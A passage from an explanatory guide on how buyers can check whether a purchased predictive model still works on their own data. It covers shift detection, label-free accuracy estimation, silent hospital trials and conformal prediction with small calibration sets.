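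2. Pool the cases, shuffle them, deal them into two new batches and calculate the measure again. Repeat this 999 times.
3. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, conclude that the two batches differ by more than chance.

For images and long records, researchers often use the *maximum mean discrepancy*. It converts each case into a long list of numbers, including combinations of inputs, and measures the distance between the two batches' average lists. It can therefore detect changes in an input's spread, or in how inputs occur together, even when each input's average stays the same.

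A detected change may be too small to matter. Suppose the seller's patients are 61 years old on average and the buyer's are 62, with a standard deviation of 15 years. A test with 200 patients from each group will rarely detect the difference, but one with 20,000 from each almost certainly will. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* also found that detection depended heavily on sample size in chest X-rays from when Covid arrived.

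Even a large change in the patients is harmless if it doesn't affect the model's score. Suppose the score is 2 × age + 3 × pulse. It stays the same if local patients are taller. It also stays the same if they are all three years older with a pulse two beats slower, because the two changes cancel out.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created harmless changes of this kind in two chest X-ray models. Each model reduces an image to 1,024 numbers and calculates its predictions from them. The researchers altered those numbers only in ways that cancel out in the final calculation, so the predictions did not change. In all six of these experiments, a test on a summary of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm, while a test on the model's outputs did not.

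They also altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as changing the brightness or adding blur. The test on the 1,024 numbers detected 97% of these changes, and the test on the outputs detected 52%. On unaltered images, each test gave false alarms 3% to 7% of the time.

A buyer interested in harm should therefore test the outputs first, but the size of a change in outputs only partly predicts the damage. In the same study, the shift in average predicted probability indicated fairly well how much the Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) worsened. For AUROC, the same signal did worse than assuming an average amount of harm. The two models were also weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71 on these images, but the researchers got the same result when they repeated the harmless changes with two better models.

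In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried an output-based test on real hospital changes, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. The test detected no shift at two hospitals that had switched to a more sensitive version of troponin, a blood test for heart damage. It did detect shifts at another hospital when the numbers of BNP and D-dimer blood tests changed. Those shifts came with losses in model performance, including a 0.12 fall in AUROC among patients with respiratory disease.

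Whether a buyer detects a shift also depends on the period over which it pools its cases. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole Covid period with earlier years, but they found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they used 14-day windows.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods try to estimate accuracy itself. They use labelled cases from the seller and unlabelled cases from the buyer.

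*Reweighting* estimates a model's accuracy at the buyer's site by weighting each kind of case in the seller's data by how common it is at that site, as the wholesaler did with foreign invoices. Suppose a model is right on 98% of the seller's domestic invoices and 80% of its foreign ones. If 30% of the buyer's invoices are foreign, the estimated accuracy is 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 80%, or 92.6%.

*Average confidence* estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a model gives an invoice a 10% chance of containing an overcharge and therefore passes it, its confidence in that answer is 90%. If the model is right on 90% of such cases, and likewise at every other level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimate is usually too high.

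*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the *confidence cut-off* method, which corrects for some of this overconfidence. The seller sets a confidence level so that the share of its labelled cases above that level equals the share the model got right. The buyer then estimates local accuracy as the share of its own cases above the same level.

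Here is the calculation with ten cases on each side. The model was right on eight of the seller's ten.

| | Confidence in each answer, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Seller's labelled cases | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 |
| Buyer's unlabelled cases | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.77, 0.72, 0.69, 0.61, 0.58 |

The cut-off is set at 0.70 because eight of the seller's cases are above it, the same number the model answered correctly. Seven of the buyer's cases are above 0.70, so the estimated local accuracy is 70%. The average confidence on the buyer's cases gives a higher estimate, 79%. On the seller's cases, average confidence was 83.5% and accuracy was 80%, so subtracting that 3.5-point gap lowers the second estimate to about 76%.

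A real calculation follows the same steps but needs hundreds of cases. The seller can send the cut-off without sharing any customer's data, and the buyer can do the rest with a spreadsheet's `COUNTIF` function. However, the product must show its confidence for every case, and many products show only a flag.

These calculations estimate overall accuracy, which can be misleading when positives are rare. If 2% of cases are positive, a model that never flags anything is 98% accurate. A buyer who can see the predicted probabilities can instead add them up over the flagged cases to estimate how many flags are correct. If 100 flagged cases have an average probability of 60%, about 60 of the flags should be correct, provided the probabilities are accurate for local cases.

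### How large the errors are

Three evaluations published in 2026 applied such methods to data from new sources, then used the labels to measure how far off the estimates were. Each also proposed its own method.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduced MOVAL, which adjusts a model's confidence separately for each answer the model can give, then combines several measures of confidence. One of the tests used a skin-lesion model on seven collections of images from other institutions.

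*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents FRAP, a method that combines the model's answers with those of a large general-purpose image model and checks how well the model's own answers match the combination. The evaluation covered 18 sets of test images, from handwritten digits to satellite photographs.

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) introduced MetaEvaluator in *Learning to Evaluate*. The method is based on how the accuracy of many other models changes as data become less familiar. They tested it on image models and on language models that turn questions into database queries. They also tested it on models they could observe only through text output, as a buyer often would.

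The table gives the average error of each estimate of accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test data | Reweighting | Average confidence | Confidence cut-off | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, seven collections | Not tested | 20.8 | 8.3 | 3.9 (MOVAL) |
| 18 sets of images | 13.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 6.5 (FRAP) |
| Images, five new models | Not tested | Not tested | 17.5 | 3.8 (MetaEvaluator) |
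| Database queries, five new models | Not tested | Not tested | 17.7 | 3.7 (MetaEvaluator) |
| Five models seen only through text output | Not tested | Not tested | 17.9 | 4.7 (MetaEvaluator) |

A method that worked well in one evaluation may not work as well on a buyer's own cases. The cut-off method's error was about twice as large in Pham and colleagues' tests as in the other two evaluations, and the method consistently made models look better than they were. In the FRAP evaluation, average confidence was off by 2 points on handwritten digits but by 22 on one set of pictures of living things. FRAP was off by 12 points on the digits.

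MOVAL's errors are larger for the measures that most buyers need. Across its three classification tasks, the average error was 3.1 percentage points for accuracy, 15.8 for sensitivity and 24.1 for positive predictive value. If MOVAL estimated a model's sensitivity at 90%, the true figure could easily be 75%. Most of the test conditions were artificially distorted versions of small photographs, and only seven of the 197 were skin-lesion collections from real institutions.

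Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues advise against relying on MOVAL alone when false positives are the main concern. They recommend reviewing cases manually or labelling more of them when MOVAL's estimate falls below the pass mark, or when different measures of confidence disagree strongly. Setting up MOVAL requires about 60 labelled cases for each possible answer, taken from the site where the model was built.

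Another approach is to alter labelled images to look as if they came from the buyer's scanner, then run the model on them. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) tried this on chest X-rays with an image generator. The resulting changes in performance correlated at 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best standard image distortion. The effects of changes in patient demographics were harder to predict than those of a change of scanner. A buyer would need labelled images and someone who can build a realistic generator.

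A buyer choosing between products may need only a ranking. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a way to rank chest X-ray models without local labels. But the best of several products may still not perform well enough for the buyer's needs.

### Two towns with identical data

All these methods can fail, however good the mathematics. Suppose two towns, each with 1,000 buildings, use the same model to find buildings that would fail a fire inspection. Their records happen to be identical, so the model gives the same scores in both towns and flags 100 buildings in each. When inspectors visit, 80 of the flagged buildings fail in the first town but only 30 in the second, where a grant had paid for new wiring that the records don't mention.

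Before the inspections, the towns have the same flag rate, the same spread of scores and the same inputs. Any method that uses only these data and the seller's labelled cases has to give both towns the same estimate. An estimate that 80% of flags are correct would be right in the first town but 50 points too high in the second. An estimate of 55% would be off by 25 points in both, and any other estimate would be off by more in one of them. More unlabelled buildings wouldn't help, so the towns have to inspect some of the flagged ones.

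Garg and colleagues prove that even someone with perfect knowledge of the seller's labelled data and the buyer's inputs cannot determine an arbitrary model's local accuracy without an assumption that fixes P(Y|X), the chance of each answer given the input. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the same point about estimating the local share of positives. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar result for methods that give a set of possible answers instead of one.

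Knowing that one of two assumptions holds isn't enough either. In the first section's table, the model flagged 260 of the seller's 1,000 cases, and 180 of those flags were correct. Suppose it now flags 116 of 1,000 local cases, and the buyer can see only the flags.

| | If a flag means the same as before (covariate shift) | If only the share of positives has changed (label shift) |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 69% of flags are correct | Sensitivity and specificity are 90% |
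| Correct flags, out of 116 | 80 | 18 |
| Positives among the 1,000 cases | 104 | 20 |

A useful model and one that mostly raises false alarms can produce the same number of flags. Checking whether ten randomly chosen flags are correct would usually show which kind the buyer has, since the buyer would expect about seven correct flags from the useful model and one or two from the other.

### Assumptions that make an estimate possible

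Reweighting works if the seller's data include every kind of case the buyer has and if identical records carry the same risk in both places, an assumption called covariate shift. The buyer can check the first condition if the seller provides a breakdown of its cases, but can't confirm the second without outcomes. The second condition failed in the two towns, where identical records carried different risks.

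If only the share of positives has changed, the buyer can work out the new share by rearranging the flag-rate formula:

*p* = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a flag rate of 11.6% and the seller's 90% figures, the formula gives a 2% share of positives. A buyer can sometimes see that the assumption is wrong. If the model flagged only 5% of a large sample, the formula would give a negative share, so something other than the share of positives must have changed. But a plausible result doesn't confirm the assumption, as the two-column table shows.

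The confidence-based methods assume that predictions made with the same confidence are equally likely to be right at both sites. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues consider this assumption most reasonable when the scanner or imaging protocol has changed but the patients and the definition of disease have not. A buyer can ask the seller about equipment, patients and definitions, but can't verify from unlabelled cases that the model's confidence is still reliable.

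Leest and colleagues show how far off a performance estimate can be when it rests on the wrong assumption. They used a model that predicts which customers of a music-streaming service will cancel, and estimated its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the mix of customers, the estimate from reweighting was off by 0.01, whereas the estimate that assumed no change in performance was off by 0.12.

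They then simulated a failed link between two tables, which set half the customers' recorded activity to zero. Reweighting was now off by 0.16, while assuming no change was off by 0.09. Reweighting had treated customers with lost records as inactive customers, who are more likely to cancel. When Leest and colleagues know such a fault has occurred, they recreate it in old labelled cases and run the model on those. Most buyers should repair the fault first, so it makes sense to check the inputs before estimating accuracy.

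### What a buyer can do alone

A buyer with a spreadsheet can do the counting checks, although some of these checks require a few figures from the seller. The more complicated methods require an analyst.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Count cases that get no score | The buyer's own list of cases |
| Compare scores by device, site and patient group | The raw score for every case |
| Compare the flag rate with the expected one | The seller's sensitivity and specificity, and a rough local share of positives |
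| Check for missing or differently coded inputs | The seller's list of inputs, with units, codes and usual ranges |
| Reweight by one or two categories | The seller's accuracy in each category |
| Apply a confidence cut-off | The seller's cut-off, and the model's confidence for every case |
| Run formal tests, or reweight on many inputs | An analyst, and cases from the seller |
| Use MOVAL, FRAP or MetaEvaluator | An analyst, labelled cases from elsewhere and, for MetaEvaluator, a pool of other models |

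A buyer with little time should begin with the first four steps, since each can uncover a fault that can be fixed before the model is used. An accuracy estimate is mainly useful as a warning. If it falls below the pass mark, the buyer should label some cases before going further, starting with the device or group whose scores look unusual. Even if it is above the pass mark, the buyer needs labelled cases before accepting the model, because a town where 30% of flags are correct could get the same estimate as one where 80% are.

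## What does a shadow deployment reveal that past data cannot?

In a shadow deployment, the buyer runs the model on live cases while nobody acts on its output. Medical papers usually call this a silent trial. The model receives the same data at the same moment as in normal use, so the run can uncover faults that a test on old records misses. The wholesaler, for example, couldn't tell from past invoices whether its model relied on fields that the clerk had filled in later. In a live run, those fields are still empty when the model produces its score.

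### Setting one up

Suppose the wholesaler runs the invoice model in the background before committing to a full licence.

1. The firm connects the model to the feed of invoices it would use in normal operation. A tidy batch prepared by hand would not test the connection.
2. It hides the scores from the clerk, who goes on checking every invoice above €5,000. Somebody else watches for technical faults.
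3. It stores each score with the time, the model version and the inputs exactly as the model received them, because the accounting software may overwrite them later.
4. It fixes the length of the run in advance. About one invoice in 15 contains an overcharge, so collecting 100 overcharges takes about 1,500 invoices, or three months.
5. At the end, two people who haven't seen the scores check the invoices, and the firm compares their findings with the stored scores.
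6. Before the start, it writes down when it will pause or stop. It might pause if more than one invoice in ten gets no score in the first week, and reject the product if the seller can't fix the fault within a month.

*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* likewise advises hospitals to define success, suspension and stopping criteria before they begin. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and triage in oral cancer* adds that clinics also need exit criteria for later use, so they know when to withdraw a tool that has got worse. If the buyer changes the threshold or installs a new version partway through, it should count cases before and after the change separately.

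### Differences between the archive and the live feed

Hospitals often test models on a research database, which holds a processed copy of their records. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) measured how much relying on such a copy matters at the University of Michigan's hospital. The team's model estimates each day how likely an inpatient is to develop *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. New data took between a day and a week to reach the research database, too long for a daily prediction, so the team built a second feed with a delay of less than eight hours.

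The research database and the live system didn't always agree. Staff may enter a patient's temperature late and backdate it, so the database shows a reading that a live model could not have used. The database also identified inpatients by an administrative code, while the live system used the hospital's current list of patients.

From July 2020 to June 2021, the model silently scored 26,864 hospital stays and had an AUROC of 0.767. On the previous year's stays, taken from the research database, it had scored 0.778. Once the database had caught up, the researchers could extract the newer year's stays from there as well, which let them split the drop in two:

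total drop = (old year, database − new year, database) + (new year, database − new year, live feed)

The first bracket reflects a year's changes in patients and care. The second reflects the effect of the data feed, because it compares results for the same patients. Ötles and colleagues found that the feed caused most of the drop, even though the year fell during the Covid pandemic.

The fall in AUROC was small enough to be chance, but the predicted probabilities clearly got worse. The Brier score, on which lower is better, rose from 0.163 to 0.189, with confidence intervals far apart. A buyer who tested the model only on records from the database could not have detected the effect of the feed, whatever its size.

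### A hospital model that flagged every kidney

The feed can also make a model useless. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many cases resolve without treatment, but some children need surgery. Doctors usually monitor the children with repeated ultrasound scans for several years, and sometimes with invasive tests. The model was meant to predict from an ultrasound image which kidneys would need surgery. Its predictions could spare some children the invasive tests.

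*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020. A separate research team recorded the predictions, and the doctors treating the children never saw them. The training data had contained 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and the model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of those scans. On 523 scans from the silent run, it flagged every kidney, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

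The confidence interval around that 0.50 had no visible width. Random scores would have produced a wider one, so the model had probably given almost every scan the same score.

The team first looked for differences between the patients. The new children were younger, 35 weeks old on average compared with 61, and right kidneys made up 42% of the obstructed ones compared with 36%. But adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Blanking out the ages raised it to 0.57, which was still far too low.

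The main cause was the image format. The original scans were JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space, and the new ones were PNG files, which keep it. Putting the new images through the same cropping and brightness adjustments did not help. When the researchers also saved them as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of scans and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans.

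| Model and data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, random fifth of the old scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original model, first silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side added, first silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| New images saved as JPEGs, first silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained model, second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The last row is the fairest evidence of recovery, because the team had used the first trial's scans to find the fault. The model's ranking had recovered, but at the chosen threshold it still flagged nearly half of the healthy kidneys, compared with under a third in the original test on old data.

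The 711 scans also came from only 202 children, of whom only 28 had an obstruction, and the analysis treated repeat scans of the same child as independent. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls, with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. That figure is based on six scans of girls with an obstruction, for which an exact interval would run from 54% to 100%.

No test on the original collection could have revealed the fault, because those images were all JPEGs. A buyer running a purchased product in the same way would have noticed it within days, since a model that flags everything is conspicuous even before any outcome is known. Finding the cause is harder. The Toronto team included urologists and computer scientists, and it could inspect the model, retrain it and change how it processed images. A buyer would have to send the seller examples and wait for an answer.

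### Google's mammography AI in London

Google's system had done well on old mammograms before it ran silently at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services. The run covered 9,266 women between November 2023 and February 2024. As the first section described, the system's AUROC stayed at 0.98, but it flagged far too many women because its threshold had been set on images from around 2016.

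In breast screening, the flag rate is called the recall rate, because a flag means the reader would call the woman back for more tests. The table compares the AI with the first of the two human readers.

| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened at the first threshold | 1,358 | 2,320 |
| AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader's recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Women screened at the second threshold | 1,862 | 3,726 |
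| AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader's recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |

At service 2, the AI flagged about 285 women at the first threshold, while the first reader flagged 123. None of the women the AI flagged received a letter as a result.

Kelly and colleagues had planned a review after two weeks. They had no cancer outcomes by then, so they used the recall rate. Their preset target was for the AI's rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. They also wanted the number of cases needing a further reading to settle a disagreement to stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After they raised the threshold, service 1 just met the recall target. Service 2 missed it by more than three points, so raising the threshold once wasn't enough there.

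The researchers suggest that the original threshold no longer fitted because the services had newer mammography machines, the mix of women had changed, and the human readers had become less likely to recall women, especially at service 2. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which would make it easy to mistake an unusual week for a lasting change.

The run also showed how well the AI fit into the screening services' existing systems, which the old mammograms could not. A small computer at each site looked up new clinic lists, fetched the images, removed the women's names and sent the files to Google's system. Half of the AI's results were ready within 18 minutes of the screening, whereas the first human reading typically took two days. But the national screening software couldn't accept results from an AI, and it required a reason for every recall, which the AI didn't provide.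 Eight of the nine services whose staff the researchers interviewed still used paper to move cases from one reader to the next.

This was a large collaboration between Google's researchers and radiologists, physicists and other specialists from several hospitals and universities. The seller therefore helped to test its own product, although the published results were unfavourable to its first threshold. A single screening service could count recalls in the same way without such a team, but it would need the seller's help to move the threshold.

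### Two smaller runs

During the first wave of Covid, the New York hospital group NYU Langone built a model to predict from a chest X-ray whether a patient would deteriorate within four days. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent run of an early version on 375 X-rays in May and June 2020. By then about 10% of patients deteriorated, compared with 20% in the earlier test data, and the most common bad outcome had shifted from death to admission to intensive care. The AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.748 on the past data, but 38 positive cases were too few to show whether the model had got worse. The run did show that the hospital's ordinary processors could produce a prediction in about two seconds.

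Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model that predicts whether a child with a heart condition will stay for more than three days. The hospital stored the model's predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024 without showing them to clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of about 78%, compared with 88% on the earlier test set. The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% to about 22%, although the paper calls the results consistent.

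The researchers don't investigate the fall, but one possible cause is the timing of diagnosis codes. When preparing the old records, they assumed that staff knew the initial diagnoses on the day of admission, because most children arrive on referral from another hospital. If staff added some codes later, the old records contained information that the live model didn't have. A buyer could check this by comparing the stored inputs from the day of admission with the same records a month later.

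### What published silent trials measured

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value. Far fewer described how researchers had checked the model's output against the actual conditions of the clinic's patients, and these checks varied greatly in thoroughness. Researchers also paid relatively little attention to the people who would use the tool or how they would work with it.

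These omissions limit what a buyer can learn when a seller says a product has passed a silent trial, as does the lack of an agreed procedure for such trials. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that many sources recommend a shadow phase in which hospitals compare the model with current practice. But Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) notes that there are no formal guidelines for conducting one. Lana Tikhomirov, who co-wrote the review, says there that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others reported the bare minimum.

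The review is part of the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), which aims to write such guidance. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. A trial could also help a hospital choose thresholds, check data security and see whether the model works equally well for different groups of patients. Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* describes plans to include costs, law and how staff use the tool. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

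McCradden also calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", based on her experience at the Toronto hospital that built the kidney model. If many models are abandoned at this stage, the published trials probably give too favourable a picture, because teams have less reason to write those models up.

There is even less evidence from the stage after a silent trial. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of medical AI after its development and included only 18 in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Few of these studies monitored a model in live use, and most of that evidence came from radiology and rich countries. It is therefore hard to say how often a model that does well in a silent trial later does well in practice.

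### When outcomes arrive late

A silent run produces predictions immediately, but the outcomes may take years to appear. On old mammograms, Kelly and colleagues measured the AI's sensitivity at 91% for cancers found at screening and 54% for all cancers found within 39 months. The silent run had only three months of follow-up, so it could not measure the 39-month sensitivity. It also included 73 cancers, and the researchers estimate that they would need 150 to 200 cancers in each group of women to compare the AI's accuracy between groups.

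When the outcome that matters is slow to appear, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring a closely related one that appears sooner. A lender, for example, could look at missed payments in the first three months instead of waiting years for defaults. This works only as well as the early outcome predicts the later one, which the buyer should check on old cases.

Another is to take the positive cases from the archive and use the silent run for everything else. Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester did this with a commercial product that looks for 124 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Each hospital has to choose which abnormalities should move an X-ray to the front of the reading queue. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran the product on 1,282 old X-rays from patients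 with confirmed lung cancer, and silently on 13,802 new X-rays that family doctors requested in June and July 2024. A spreadsheet then showed the effect of each choice.

| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers moved forward | New X-rays moved forward | X-rays to read for each cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% | 12 |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% | 23 |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% | 39 |

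A group of radiologists and other clinicians chose the 32. Adding the other nine would have caught 18 more of the 1,282 known cancers, but it would have moved over a third of all new X-rays to the front of the queue, too many for prioritizing to be useful.

The third column is a simple count, so the team could calculate it without knowing patients' outcomes. For the last column, they assumed that 1% of the new patients had a visible cancer. Specificity hardly depended on this assumption, staying between 78.7% and 79.9% when they tried values from 0.5% to 2%. The number of X-rays to read for each cancer depends on it much more, and would roughly double if only 0.5% of patients had cancer.

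The second column is probably too favourable. The team left out cancers that the original radiologist had not described as abnormal, so the column does not show whether the AI would catch cancers that people miss. The cancer images were also at least two years older than the new ones, and in the Swedish mammography simulation a similar mismatch made AI look better than it was. Some authors worked for the AI company or for the firm supplying the software platform. Still, this is one of the few examples of buyers using their own silent run to set up a purchased product, and the spreadsheet is available to others.

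### When existing care changes the outcome

If the New York model correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, but the doctor has already noticed and treats the patient successfully, the warning counts as a false alarm. In Toronto, the outcome was whether a child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. A model could score well there by predicting what surgeons do, even when they operate unnecessarily.

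In London, a cancer that only the AI flagged would also have counted as a false alarm, unless it was found within three months. The readers didn't know about the flag, so they had no reason to recall the woman. The short silent run could therefore show that the AI's results differed from the readers', but not always which were right.

Past records have the same problem, so it is no reason to prefer them. In a silent run, at least, the model's alerts can't affect the outcomes, as they could have in the study of Epic's second sepsis model in live use. Where a second look is harmless, the buyer can have people check some of the cases that only the model flagged. The wholesaler can do this with invoices at little cost. A hospital can have radiologists reread images, but it can't take biopsies from women nobody has recalled.

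Hospitals should also decide before the run what to do if someone monitoring it sees a warning that looks urgent. Acting on the warning would spoil the comparison for that patient, but that is a small loss if the patient is in danger.

### What a hidden output can't test

A silent run can measure how many alerts staff would have received, as one did for Epic's sepsis model in Boston, but not how they would respond to them. Staff might trust the model too much, ignore it or find it a nuisance, and a nurse might stop reading the alerts before the end of a shift.

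*Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends separate tests with users, to see whether they understand the tool and whether they accept its mistakes too readily, followed by a small pilot in which a person must approve each decision and the old procedure remains available. Some of the user testing can happen during the silent run. Kwong and colleagues had people with no training try the kidney model's screen and found that getting a prediction took less than a minute. Of the 44 families they surveyed, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who didn't were worried about losing contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about AI.

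These results show that people could use the tool and that most families would allow it. Finding out whether doctors would make better decisions with it still requires a trial in which they see its output.

### Paying for the connection first

A silent run costs money before the model has saved any. Michigan had to write its own software to obtain data quickly enough. The London study needed a special connection to the screening system and approval from a research ethics committee and several national bodies. Kwong and colleagues advise hospitals to have enough patients, AI expertise, data storage and a senior clinician who can secure funding, but many small buyers have none of these.

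The costs can be much lower. The Manchester hospitals ran the product on an existing commercial platform, exported its findings as ordinary data files and treated the exercise as a service review, which did not require formal ethical approval. A buyer that adopts the product would have to build most of the connection anyway. If the product fails, the buyer loses the money spent on the connection but avoids a worse loss. A buyer can reduce this risk by making the seller pay for the connection until the product passes.

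A firm that can't afford even this can have someone upload each morning's cases by hand and save the results where the decision-makers won't see them. Manual uploads would not have revealed the faults in the automatic connections, but they would still test the model on current cases, in the format they arrive in and with only the information available that morning.

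## What do conformal methods guarantee, and with how few cases?

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers, built to contain the correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. Researchers call that share *coverage*. These sets suit medicine because doctors already work from lists of possible diagnoses, according to *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (Jessica, 2024), a post on a statistics blog.

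Conformal methods work with any model that scores each possible answer, and their guarantee holds however few labelled cases the buyer has. But the guarantee holds only on average over many possible sets of labelled cases, and a buyer has just one set. It also fails if later cases differ from the labelled ones.

### From scores to a set of answers

Suppose a city buys a model that sends residents' complaints to one of five departments. The model gives each department a probability. The city has 19 past complaints for which it knows the correct department, and it wants 90% coverage. These 19 complaints are its *calibration set*. The most common version of the method, *split conformal prediction*, works like this:

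1. Score how badly the model fits each labelled case. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so 70% for the correct department gives a score of 0.30.
2. Sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 18th smallest as the cut-off. With *n* calibration cases, the position is (*n* + 1) × target, rounded up, which here is 20 × 0.9 = 18.
4. For each new complaint, score every department in the same way and output all those at or below the cut-off.

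Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44, 0.52, 0.60, 0.71, 0.78 and 0.94. The cut-off is the 18th score, 0.78, which `=SMALL(A1:A19,18)` finds in a spreadsheet. Each set therefore contains every department with a probability of at least 22%.

For a complaint about a fallen tree, the model gives 55% to roads, 30% to parks, 8% to housing, 5% to waste and 2% to taxes. The conformal method outputs the set "roads or parks", and a clerk decides. If the model gives 96% to waste, the set contains only waste. If it gives 20% to each department, the set is empty, and a clerk also reviews the complaint.

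The 90% comes from how the new complaint's score for its correct department ranks when grouped with the 19 old scores. If the 20 complaints are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, and whenever it is, the set includes the correct department.

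In general, if no two scores are equal,

target ≤ average coverage ≤ target + 1/(*n* + 1)

The argument doesn't require the model to be any good. A poor model gives high scores to correct answers, which raises the cut-off and makes the sets larger.

A 90% target needs at least nine calibration cases. With eight, the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only safe cut-off is infinite and every set contains every answer. A 95% target needs at least 19 cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

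### Why one calibration set can fall short

The city draws 19 complaints once and uses the resulting cut-off for months. If those complaints happened to be easy, the cut-off is too low for every complaint that follows. The 90% guarantee is an average over all the sets of 19 the city might have drawn, including the easy ones.

The chance of bad luck is easy to calculate. True coverage is below 80% only if at least 18 of the 19 calibration scores fall among the lowest 80% of all possible scores. The chance of that is

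19 × 0.8^18 × 0.2 + 0.8^19 = 8.3%

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that true coverage follows a Beta(*m*, *n* − *m* + 1) distribution when the cut-off is the *m*th smallest of *n* scores. The spreadsheet formula `=BETA.DIST(0.8,18,2,TRUE)` gives the same 8.3%. The table applies the formula to other calibration sets with a 90% target.

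| Calibration cases | Cut-off | Chance that true coverage is below 85% | Chance that it is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10th smallest | 20% | 11% |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 20% | 8% |
| 50 | 46th smallest | 11% | 2% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 6% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 181st smallest | 1.5% | Under 0.1% |

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) found the same spread in practice. The researchers trained a model to sort microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, then calibrated it many times on different small sets of images. Average coverage was above the 90% target, as the theory guarantees. But 19% of the 10-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% given by the formula. This shortfall disappeared only when the calibration sets had 200 images.

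They object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. They think the claim effectively assumes that a hospital recalibrates on fresh cases before each use, which they consider infeasible. Their argument is consistent with the mathematics, but they worry that a clinician who reads "guaranteed 90%" will think the guarantee applies to the one cut-off the hospital has.

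Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues proposed a correction in the same month, December 2025. The buyer chooses a minimum coverage and how confident it wants to be of reaching it, rather than aiming for 90% on average, and then picks a higher cut-off that meets both requirements. With 100 cases, for example, the standard rule uses the 91st smallest score as the cut-off. Using the 96th instead gives 95% confidence that true coverage is at least 90%.

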